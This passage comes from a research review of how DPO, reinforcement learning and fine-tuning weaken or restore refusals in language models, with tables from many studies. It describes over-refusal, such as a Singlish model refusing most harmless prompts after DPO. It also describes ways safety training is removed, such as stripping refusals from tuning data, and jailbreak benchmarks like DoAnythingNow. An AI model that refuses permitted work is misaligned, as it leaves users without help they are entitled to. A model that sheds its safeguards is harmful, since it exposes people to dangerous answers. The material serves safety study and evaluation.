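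The advantage of the safety text also shrank with more pretraining. It was 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true advantage at that checkpoint could easily be zero.

Community developers normally start from fully pretrained models, so the 4-trillion-token checkpoint is the most relevant to them. After the same SFT and DPO, its web-text branch still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts, 70.9% of BeaverTails prompts and 84.7% of unsafe XSTest prompts, an average of 85.1%. DPO can have lowered this branch's average refusal rate by at most 14.9 points, since the rate could not have been above 100% beforehand. That is less than half the 32.2-point drop at the early checkpoint, which has the same number of parameters.

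### Checking the keyword count

These refusal rates come from a search for stock phrases, which counts "I'm sorry you're having trouble, here is how to do it" as a refusal and misses refusals that are worded unusually. If DPO only changed how the model phrases its refusals, much of the apparent drop in refusals would be measurement error.

To check the keyword scores, Lu and colleagues generated new, longer answers from the two main branches, before and after DPO, and scored them both by keyword and with WildGuard, a trained classifier that judges from an answer's meaning whether it is a refusal. The two methods agreed on 97–99% of answers. Averaged over five sets of prompts, the refusal rate fell 9.3 points less in the safety-text branch than in the web-text branch by keyword, and 8.2 points less by WildGuard.

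The check mainly concerns the difference between branches, but it also makes the total erosion credible. If the methods disagree on at most 3% of answers, switching methods can change a refusal rate by at most 3 points and a before-and-after difference by at most 6, far less than the 32 points the web-text branch lost.

### Learning rate, model family and reinforcement learning

Reducing DPO's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ preserved more refusals in both branches. Results for Pythia-1B, a model from another family, went in the same direction. Its web-text branch fell from 84.3% to 59.0% and its safety-text branch from 79.6% to 69.1%.

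Lu and colleagues also replaced DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt and favours those with higher rewards. They trained the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 59% in both OLMo branches, while refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. In a second arithmetic game, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points respectively. The arithmetic runs used no preference pairs, so neither the judgements in UltraFeedback nor likelihood displacement under DPO can be the only cause of refusal erosion.

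Larger models have stayed safer after similar training. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters kept or improved their safety on five sets of harmful prompts after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They start from the same result as DPO, that the best possible model scales each answer's original probability according to its reward. No answer to a request for a weapon earns a reward for correct arithmetic, so the model should respond exactly as before. More generally, they prove that safety stays constant whenever success and safety are statistically independent.

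This theorem applies to an ideal model that can change its answers to one prompt without affecting the others. Real networks cannot do this, and the small OLMo model refused less often after training with this kind of reward. The theorem shows that the reward does not favour less safe behaviour, but it does not rule out side effects of the training.

### Different preference data, different losses

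Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. When Lu and colleagues used these votes instead of UltraFeedback, refusal fell by only 9.1 points in the web-text branch and 6.8 in the safety-text branch. However, the Arena set had about 20,000 usable pairs, and training took about 160 steps, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback. Per 100 steps, refusal in the web-text branch fell by 5.7 points with Arena data and 6.9 with UltraFeedback. Most of the difference between the two datasets could therefore come from the shorter Arena run.

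The order was reversed in a larger model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, an assistant built on Llama 2 by SFT, and ran DPO separately on 14 preference datasets. Its safety score, where higher is better, averages results on XSTest and on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text about social groups.

| Preference data | Pairs | Safety score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
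| None (after SFT) | – | 91.8 | – |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | +1.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 91.9 | +0.1 |
| Orca pairs | 12,859 | 90.5 | −1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | −24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | −33.7 |

The Arena datasets did by far the most damage, although both are smaller than UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The comparison is strong evidence that the choice of data matters, since every row has the same starting model and algorithm.

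The flat score for UltraFeedback is harder to interpret. XSTest includes both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that refuses less often overall may lose points on the harmful ones and gain them on the harmless ones. The score could stay at 92 even if the model refused somewhat fewer harmful prompts.

Even a dataset with safety content can weaken related behaviour. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on HH-RLHF, about a quarter of which concerns harmlessness. They tested each model before tuning, after SFT, and after either DPO or PPO. Toxicity hardly changed. In a privacy test, the user told the model a personal detail, stressed that it was confidential and then asked for it. The models disclosed such details more often after tuning, and most of the increase came from DPO or PPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to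 preference pairs that reward helpfulness and so make the model more willing to comply. Agreement with stereotyped statements also rose, from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during SFT.

### PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO

The training algorithm can also affect how much safety a model loses. On the 2023 Arena data, Ivison and colleagues measured a safety score of 79.4 after PPO and 67.3 after DPO, so the model lost roughly half as much safety with PPO. On their other four datasets, the two algorithms' scores differed by less than one point.

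Janiak and colleagues compared four algorithms using data that was only partly general. They combined 9,686 ordinary instruction pairs with 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe. All four algorithms made the model safer. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, according to a judge model. Only the first set of prompts resembles the training data.

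| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

On familiar prompts, all four algorithms brought the rate of harmful answers below 8%. On the DataAdvisor prompts, the DPO and PPO models almost never gave a harmful answer, but the ORPO model did so half the time. Janiak and colleagues think the SFT term in ORPO's loss may explain its poor performance on new prompts. The algorithms were also trained with different settings (ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's), so the ranking may not hold for other runs.

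The models wrongly refused only about 1–2% of harmless prompts in most of these tests. This is a weak check for over-refusal because the prompts were ordinary instructions, and few resembled harmful requests. The experiment does show that DPO can greatly increase safety when half the preference pairs favour safer responses, so the decline in OLMo's safety is not an inevitable result of the DPO loss.

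### Lab-aligned models with seven and eight billion parameters

Taraghi and colleagues came closest to what many community developers do. They used popular tools and datasets to tune their four lab-aligned models, which came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. Some runs used DPO on about 20,800 UltraFeedback pairs, and others used SFT on UltraFeedback or UltraChat.

Across all runs, the share of answers that a judge model rated safe fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. The average effects of DPO and SFT were less than two points apart, but the changes in safety varied less under DPO, with a standard deviation of 3.45 points compared with 9.85 under SFT.

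The choice of parameter-efficient method affected safety more than the choice between SFT and DPO. LoRA and IA³, which rescales some of the model's internal values, mostly preserved safety or raised it slightly. Prompt tuning and P-tuning, which train extra vectors that the model receives along with the user's prompt, tended to reduce it. Since nearly all the adapters on Hugging Face use LoRA, these results are fairly reassuring for developers who tune a lab-aligned model on UltraFeedback.

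These results call for caution. The DPO results cover only three models because technical problems prevented the team from running DPO on Gemma, which had the largest decline. The team also discarded 29 of the 264 tuned models, ten because they produced invalid probabilities and 19 because they could no longer hold a useful conversation. A small average change can also hide larger changes in particular categories. Answers about fraud, adult content and child abuse became less safe, while those about malware became safer.

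The contrast with OLMo may arise partly because Taraghi and colleagues counted safe answers, which need not be refusals, while Lu and colleagues counted refusals.

### SFT and the variation between identical runs

SFT on ordinary instructions can also reduce safety, so a drop in safety after DPO does not show that preference pairs are especially dangerous. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of instructions with example answers. They used 14,624 examples from each, with the safety-related questions removed. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the unsafe requests in *SORRY-Bench*.

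The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the base versions. If the team used the base versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer requests rather than losing safety training.

The experiment's most useful result for other researchers is the variation between runs. After four passes over Dolly, two of the Llama models that Fraser and colleagues trained fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440, although the models differed only in their random seed. A researcher who ran DPO once and SFT once could easily report a nine-point advantage for either method when there was none.

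Some of this variation arises because a tuned model can answer the same request differently each time. One tuned Llama model, asked twice in the same words for an insult aimed at Asian students, scolded the user the first time and wrote xenophobic remarks the second. When the team repeated the whole test five times on individual models, the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

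By this standard the main OLMo result is solid. The web-text branch's average erosion of 32.2 points had a standard deviation of only 0.8 across three seeds. The model always chose its most likely next token during testing, which removes sampling randomness. But Lu and colleagues repeated only SFT, DPO and testing for each seed, not the last stretch of pretraining, so the differences between branches are somewhat less certain than the standard deviations suggest.

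Fraser and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of new content from the effect of training itself. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with the original answers, which suggests that unfamiliar content or formatting causes most of the increase in SFT. Preference pairs built from a model's own answers might be safer for the same reason, but DPO still removed many refusals when Razin and colleagues used such pairs in their *SORRY-Bench* experiment.

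### What small models can show about larger ones

The OLMo experiment is good evidence that ordinary preference data can remove refusals, because the team controlled the whole process from pretraining onwards. Its 32-point loss is probably a poor guide to what would happen in a large commercial model, because the early checkpoint had seen only about 1% as much text as the finished one. After DPO, it scored 26% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%.

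The fully pretrained version lost less than half as much, Tülu 2 13B kept its safety score under UltraFeedback, and the lab-aligned models changed little on average. These results do not establish that larger models resist erosion, because none of these preference-tuning experiments measured refusals in several sizes of an otherwise identical model. The OLMo checkpoints all have one billion parameters, so the difference between them came from more pretraining rather than greater size. The extent of a laboratory's safety training could also matter.

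Large models can also become less safe when tuned on unsuitable data. Tülu 2 13B's safety score fell by 25 to 34 points after DPO on Arena votes. Cao and colleagues found weakened refusal in models with up to 32 billion parameters after SFT on harmless data. The small experiments give developers with large models good reason to test refusals before and after tuning, but they can't be used to predict how large the drop will be.

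### More harm or less over-refusal?

Some of the lost refusals were unnecessary. Lu and colleagues tested this with OR-Bench, which has a "hard" set of harmless or borderline prompts that models often refuse and a "toxic" set of harmful ones. The web-text branch's refusal rate fell 13.5 points more than the safety-text branch's on the hard set and 11.3 points more on the toxic set. The safety-text branch therefore kept a general tendency to refuse but did not get better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

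*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen2.5 1.5B model that its researchers had trained for safety with DPO. The model refused 69% of harmless test prompts before further fine-tuning on harmless data and 32% afterwards. Most users would welcome that change, but the model's score on school mathematics also fell, from 63% to 37%.

After DPO, both Pythia branches refused about 38% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, but the safety-text branch refused 69% of harmful prompts and the web-text branch only 59%. In this model, the web-text branch therefore lost more refusals of harmful requests than the safety-text branch did, without over-refusing less.

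A model that stops refusing a harmful prompt does not necessarily give a harmful answer. WildGuard also rates how harmful an answer is, and by that measure the two OLMo branches differed only weakly, if at all. A model that guesses on exam questions may have little dangerous knowledge to share. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asks for insults to use on a mother-in-law over politics. The tuned Llama 1B model replied with a vague remark about the economy, and the tuned Mistral 7B model wrote a list of obscene insults. The *SORRY-Bench* judge counted both as fulfilling the request, but their toxicity scores were 0.04 and 0.90.

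The same difference appeared across their hate-speech prompts. Fine-tuning on Dolly made Llama 1B comply more often without making its answers much more toxic, whereas Mistral 7B's answers became clearly more toxic on average. They tested only one model of each size, so the difference could come from model family rather than size. Even so, harmless answers from one-billion-parameter models are not reassuring, because a more capable model that lost the same refusals could give more harmful answers to the requests it accepted.

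## Experiments with preference data about safety

Developers can add safety pairs to their preference data. In each pair, the chosen answer handles a harmful request better than the rejected one. DPO on such pairs has made lab-aligned models safer and has partly restored refusals in an uncensored model. It has also produced a model that refused most harmless questions, and some safety datasets have had little effect. The outcome depends mainly on who wrote the answers, which harms the pairs cover, and whether the data also includes harmless prompts.

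### Human-written and self-generated refusals

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters built by the Chinese video company Bilibili. After SFT, the team used DPO to improve the model's writing, instruction following and safety, and compared two ways of making the safety pairs. The first took the chosen answer from a collection of human-written refusals and used the SFT model's own reply as the rejected answer. In the second, the team used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the SFT model to refuse, and used the resulting refusal as the chosen answer.

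The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting. The self-generated ones taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects, so the team adopted them. The team attributes the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model typically gives each token a probability of one in twenty. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, so training probably had to change the model more to make them likely.

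The team's example suggests that generic refusals also give a model little help in learning which requests to refuse. When a user asks how to create a harmful computer virus, the human-written refusal contains an apology, a statement that the question can't be answered "for now" and an invitation to ask another. This text would fit any prompt. The model's own refusal includes an explanation of the damage viruses do and a suggestion to learn how to protect a computer. The comparison does not separate the effect of generic wording from that of perplexity. Bilibili published no refusal rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

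### Pairs whose answers come from different models

A model's own answers also did better in a larger experiment. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ran SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them from PKU-SafeRLHF, and then DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts from the same dataset. Only the source of the answers varied. The table shows the percentage of 100 AdvBench requests that received an answer GPT-4o rated 5 out of 5 for harm, the highest score.

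| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Average, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen, from the dataset | Model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger open-weight model's | Model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 |
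| Human-chosen, from the dataset | Human-rejected, from the dataset | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers. All six models were safest when both answers in each pair came from the model being tuned. When the rejected answers came from that model, GPT-4o's answers were among the least effective as preferred answers.

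When both the chosen and rejected answers came from the dataset, the models gave harmful answers to 26% of requests on average. Keeping the same chosen answers but replacing the rejected ones with the model's own raised this to 57%. The chosen answers alone don't explain this increase, which seems to come from the mismatch between the two sources.

Wang and colleagues argue that a mismatch lets the model reduce the loss without learning about safety. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and a much smaller model wrote every rejected one, the model being trained can tell them apart by style alone. A simple linear classifier separated the chosen and rejected answers in such pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for the two overlapped when the model had written both. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell close to zero within the first few steps. DPO's updates shrink as the margin between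 chosen and rejected answers grows, so the remaining steps would have taught the model little.

The safest models came from moderately separable pairs. Pairs that are very hard to separate also worked less well, perhaps because their answers hardly differ in safety. In an extreme case, Razin and colleagues' *SORRY-Bench* experiment, most pairs contained two similar refusals, and DPO on them lowered refusal rates. A model's own answers are therefore useful only if some are clearly safer than others. Bilibili's system prompt is one way to get that contrast from a model that would otherwise comply.

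It is unclear which features the models exploited. Wang and colleagues removed three likely ones from the pairs with human-chosen answers. The share of requests that received harmful answers was 51% before these changes, 49% after matching the average length of the two answers, 60% after removing formatting debris, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance to the prompt. With only 100 test requests, none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from chance.

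Bilibili's model refused too much when it learned from other people's refusals, while Wang and colleagues' models answered too many harmful requests when they learned from other authors' answers. One explanation that fits both results, though neither team tested it, is that DPO teaches a model whatever feature most easily distinguishes the chosen answers. With stock refusals, that feature would be the refusal itself, and with GPT-4o's more varied answers, it could be a manner of writing.

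*More is Less* also does not report scores for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs lowered safety or only failed to raise it. Nor does it report over-refusal. Wang and colleagues found that the source of the answers hardly affected average scores on five general tests, but they trained the models for those tests on UltraFeedback prompts, not safety prompts.

### Harmless prompts and over-refusal

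In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) show how severe over-refusal can become. They worked on Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, and started from SEA-Lion v2.1, an assistant based on Llama 3 8B that had no explicit safety training. They made prompts from posts on Singaporean forums. For each unsafe prompt, the chosen answer was a refusal written by GPT-4o, and the rejected answer was SEA-Lion's original reply. Each safe prompt had only SEA-Lion's own answer, marked as good.

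DPO could therefore use only the unsafe prompts, while KTO could use both the unsafe and the safe ones. The team tested each model on 12,500 prompts of each kind.

| Training | Unsafe prompts: toxic replies (%) | Unsafe prompts: refused (%) | Safe prompts: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
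| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

DPO alone made the model refuse more than two-thirds of harmless prompts. When every preference pair has an unsafe prompt and a refusal as the chosen answer, refusing always lowers the loss, and the data contains no examples of prompts the model should answer.

Lim and colleagues recommend KTO, but the table gives little reason to prefer KTO's loss to DPO's. When trained with only the unsafe prompts, KTO after SFT refused even more harmless prompts than DPO did. KTO's advantage came from the safe prompts. A developer could also use these with DPO, by marking a helpful answer as preferred over a needless refusal. Janiak and colleagues' models, trained on a roughly equal mixture of general and safety data, rarely refused ordinary prompts.

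Most of the improvement in refusals came from SFT, which raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 9.3% to 98.5% and barely changed it on safe ones. A developer with good example refusals may therefore not need preference tuning to make a model refuse unsafe prompts. Running SFT before DPO also reduced over-refusal from 69.4% to 24.0%.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, recommend the same order for a different kind of training. They leave the model's parameters unchanged and train a short sequence of vectors that the model receives before every prompt. SFT alone produced fluent text but only limited gains in safety, while DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse. Their chosen answers came from a separate, safer model and their rejected ones from the model they were patching. The same arrangement did badly in *More is Less*, but here the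 two stages together reduced toxicity, gender bias and harmful answers.

### Restoring refusals in an uncensored model

Training an uncensored model on safety pairs tests whether a later developer can reverse an earlier developer's uncensoring. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (*QA-LIGN*, 2025) started from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B that is publicly available on Hugging Face. For 1,600 harmful prompts, they used the answer from Meta's lab-aligned Llama 3.1 8B as the chosen one and the uncensored model's answer as the rejected one. They included no harmless prompts. The table gives unsafe-response rates on three test sets, as judged by Meta's Llama Guard 3, and the refusal rate on 200 harmless prompts.

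| Test | Uncensored model | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: unsafe responses (%) | 91.2 | 82.2 | 56.2 |
| StrongReject: unsafe responses (%) | 78.3 | 48.9 | 25.8 |
| SORRY-Bench: unsafe responses (%) | 63.6 | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| Harmless prompts: refused (%) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

Even the longer run only partly repaired the model, which still gave unsafe responses to more than half of the AdvBench requests. More training made it safer but also raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 4.8% to 6.5%, a difference of only three or four prompts out of 200. Meta's own version refused more of the same prompts, about 15%.

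Dineen and colleagues also say that DPO with smaller batches may make a model safer but worsens its answers to harmless prompts. Their longer run used batches of 4 pairs and their shorter run used batches of 16, so comparing the two runs does not isolate the effect of extra steps.

This over-refusal is far milder than in the Singlish experiment, although neither DPO dataset included harmless prompts. The test prompts may explain part of the difference. Lim and colleagues drew their safe and unsafe prompts from the same forums, which would make them harder to tell apart. The two datasets also took their chosen answers from different models, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

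*QA-LIGN* mainly concerns another training method, reinforcement learning with a reward based on 167 questions about whether an answer is harmless, honest and helpful. After 100 steps on the same harmful prompts, the resulting model refused only 0.67% of the harmless ones. Its average unsafe-response rate across six test sets was 18.7%, compared with 34.9% for the short DPO run and 18.4% for the long one. By rewarding helpfulness directly, Dineen and colleagues got a model about as safe as the one from the longer DPO run, with fewer needless refusals. The method takes much more computation because another language model has to answer the questions for every reply generated in training.

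### Repair methods and coverage

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compared six methods of repairing models that had lost their safety training, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Four methods were forms of parameter-efficient SFT, including LoRA and QLoRA, and the other two were DPO and ORPO. Three judge models voted on the answers to 1,900 unsafe questions. The other half of the paper shows that further training can remove the safety behaviour of lab-aligned models, though some are much more resistant than others.

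DPO restored safety best overall, except in models that had lost it through LoRA or QLoRA training. This exception matters because most adapters on Hugging Face use LoRA. DPO also noticeably reduced Llama's general ability, measured on factual questions, mathematics, reading and common sense, but hardly changed Gemma's scores. Other methods could also reduce general ability. In one case, repairing a Llama model with LoRA lowered its average score on these tests from 77.5 to 55.8, which the team attributes to a weaker ability to follow instructions.

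Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO generalises better because it trains the model to distinguish safer answers, while SFT and the SFT term in ORPO train it to imitate the exact wording of the safe answers. Janiak and colleagues offer a similar explanation for ORPO's poor results on unfamiliar prompts. Neither team isolated the effect of the SFT term in an experiment.

Repairs also worked better with pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF than with pairs from HH-RLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF set contained 950 pairs, 50 for each of 19 kinds of harm, and the HH-RLHF set contained 500 pairs, 50 for each of 10 kinds. In a repair of Llama with ORPO, the HH-RLHF pairs reduced the unsafe-response rate only from 74% to 63%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the PKU-SafeRLHF set's better results to its larger size and broader coverage.

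Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, because the best repair used only 390 preference pairs. Each pair took a question that the researchers had used to make the model unsafe and contrasted an explicit refusal, the chosen answer, with a harmful one. Someone repairing a stranger's model would not normally have data that matches the damage so exactly, and data with broad coverage is the obvious substitute.

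Repair can also make an already safe model less safe. The original Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to only about 2% of the questions, and most attempts to remove its safety training failed. Repairing the resulting models, which were still largely intact, with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. The datasets may be responsible, because a chosen answer in HH-RLHF only had to be less harmful than the other reply and could easily be worse than what Gemma would have written.

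A developer can remove such pairs before training. Arif and colleagues score the risk of both answers and apply two filters. The first discards pairs whose scores are too close together, and the second discards pairs whose chosen answer is too risky, however large the gap. For example, if risk runs from 0 to 1, the filters might require a gap of at least 0.3 and a chosen answer with a risk of at most 0.2. A pair whose chosen answer scores 0.5 and whose rejected answer scores 0.9 would pass the first filter but fail the second, because 0.5 is above the limit. Both filters depend on how good the scores are.

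### Gains from balanced DPO

Zhao and colleagues trained two lab-aligned models and Vicuna 7B, a community model based on Llama 2, with balanced DPO (B-DPO). This variant of DPO gives less weight to whichever answer the model already understands better. They used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Half concerned unsafe requests, with a safe answer chosen over an unsafe one. The other half concerned safe requests and kept the dataset's original preferences.

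The table gives the percentage of requests that each model handled safely. StrongReject contains direct requests. In the GCG rows, an automated attack adds text to the request to try to make the model comply.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | SimPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | StrongReject | 80.5 | 84.0 | 78.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | GCG | 97.4 | 93.5 | 85.1 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | StrongReject | 47.1 | 70.3 | 61.1 | 73.5 |
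| Mistral 7B | GCG | 77.0 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | StrongReject | 67.5 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 75.4 | 90.5 | 63.8 | 90.9 |

Of these three methods, only B-DPO improved every row. Ordinary DPO made all three models safer on direct requests but made Qwen and Mistral easier to attack. SimPO did worse than DPO on direct requests for every model and left Qwen slightly below its starting point. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect safety even when the safety pairs are identical. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the strength of B-DPO's reweighting by comparing five values on Qwen with StrongReject, which may have inflated B-DPO's score on that test.

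The measured drawbacks were small. Neither DPO nor B-DPO changed any model's score on school mathematics by more than about 1.5 points. Mistral's score fell more on HHH, which tests whether a model favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. It dropped from 94.6% to 88.7% after DPO and to 90.5% after B-DPO. B-DPO took 1.9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 for DPO. However, the team used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so some of the gain in safety could have come from models refusing more requests of every kind.

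### Bias, truthfulness and privacy

In 2024, Li and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models on HH-RLHF. Their results show that preference pairs about safety may not protect other kinds of trustworthiness. The models improved most at recognising wrongdoing. When given short descriptions of immoral actions, they failed to identify the actions as wrong 56.8% of the time before training, 40.3% after DPO and 38.3% after PPO.

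Other measures worsened. Averaged over the models and both algorithms, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 25% of its starting value, mostly during SFT. Disclosure of private details rose by 12%, and agreement with stereotyped statements by 150%. Li and colleagues suggest that preferences for helpful answers taught the models to agree with users, which would raise agreement with stereotypes.

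The data also helps explain why toxicity hardly changed. A classifier rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers slightly increased toxicity, and DPO or PPO, which also use comparisons with worse answers, then reduced it. These models are old and had little or no earlier safety training, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. A developer who adds safety pairs today would still need to test truthfulness and privacy separately, because pairs about harmful requests rarely cover either.

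## Published safety scores of open recipes and lab-aligned models

The most complete published safety scores for each stage of training come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that releases its data, code and intermediate models. Ai2 built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, but for Olmo 3 it also did the pretraining.

Tülu 3 is technically a community model because Meta made its base model, but Ai2 has far more money and staff than most community developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the 32-billion-parameter version would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took about nine of the 56 days. At the same GPU price, one Zephyr run would cost $64 to $128. Ai2's scores show how safe a well-funded team can make a model with published methods, but they are poor evidence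 of how safe hobbyists' releases usually are.

### Models built on Llama 3.1

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) scored their models on six tests. *HarmBench* consists mostly of direct harmful requests. DoAnythingNow wraps such requests in instructions to play a character who ignores all rules, and JailbreakTrigger uses 13 kinds of attack. WildGuardTest mixes direct requests with attacks. *XSTest* and WildJailbreakTest also include harmless prompts, which the model should answer. The WildGuard classifier labels each answer as a refusal or not, and the score is the percentage of prompts that the model handles correctly.

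| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | WildGuardTest | JailbreakTrigger | DoAnythingNow | WildJailbreakTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82.8 | 92.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 45.0 | 65.6 | 75.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.4 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 16.0 | 50.7 | 56.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.1 | 91.8 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 75.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 98.4 | 90.4 | 99.2 | 95.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 93.1 |
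| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 94.4 | 92.4 | 98.9 | 87.0 | 69.7 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 94.7 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 85.5 | 62.0 | 78.8 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 80.6 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86.3 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 93.3 | 66.0 | 87.0 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 54.7 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 56.3 | 26.7 | 53.8 | 57.9 |
| Nemotron 70B | 84.4 | 92.0 | 84.9 | 60.5 | 36.3 | 56.1 | 69.0 |
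| Tülu 3 70B, after SFT | 98.8 | 91.1 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 94.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after DPO | 97.8 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 87.0 | 69.0 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 67.7 | 86.2 | 88.3 |

Tülu 3 scored highest on safety after SFT. DPO lowered the average safety score by 5.9 points in the 8B model and 5.4 points in the 70B model. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, lowered it slightly further in both. In the 405B model, the average fell from 87.7 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO, then rose to 86.7 after the last stage.

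Much of the loss came from DoAnythingNow, where DPO lowered the 8B model's score by 18.6 points and the 70B model's by 24.7. *HarmBench* scores fell by only 4.0 and 1.0 points, and *XSTest* scores rose. DPO therefore weakened the models' resistance to attacks far more than their refusal of direct requests.

Despite this decline, the finished 8B and 70B Tülu 3 models scored 10 to 12 points higher than Meta's assistants of the same size. At 405B parameters, Tülu 3 had no advantage, scoring 86.7 against 86.8 for Llama 3.1. A model can lose some safety during preference tuning and still score higher than the laboratory's version if its score was high enough beforehand.

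### Hermes 3 and the role of DPO

Hermes 3, from the independent developer Nous Research, also started from Llama 3.1. Its 70B model averaged 57.9, almost 19 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct and 30 below Tülu 3. Hermes 3 scored higher than Llama on *XSTest*, 89.3 to 87.1, but that result alone is misleading. More than half of the *XSTest* prompts are harmless, so a model that seldom refuses gets most of those right.

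DPO did not cause Hermes 3's low average, because Ai2 tested only the 70B and 405B models, which were released without it. The 405B model averaged 65.8. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) report in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* that DPO brought negligible gains at those two sizes, so they released the SFT versions. They kept DPO only for the 8B model, where it slightly raised most of their test scores.

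The SFT data is a more likely cause, because Teknium and colleagues removed refusals from it and trained the models to follow instructions exactly and neutrally. They argue that guardrails belong in the systems people build around a model, not in the model. They also describe Hermes 3 as highly sensitive to its system prompt, so a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests might improve these scores.

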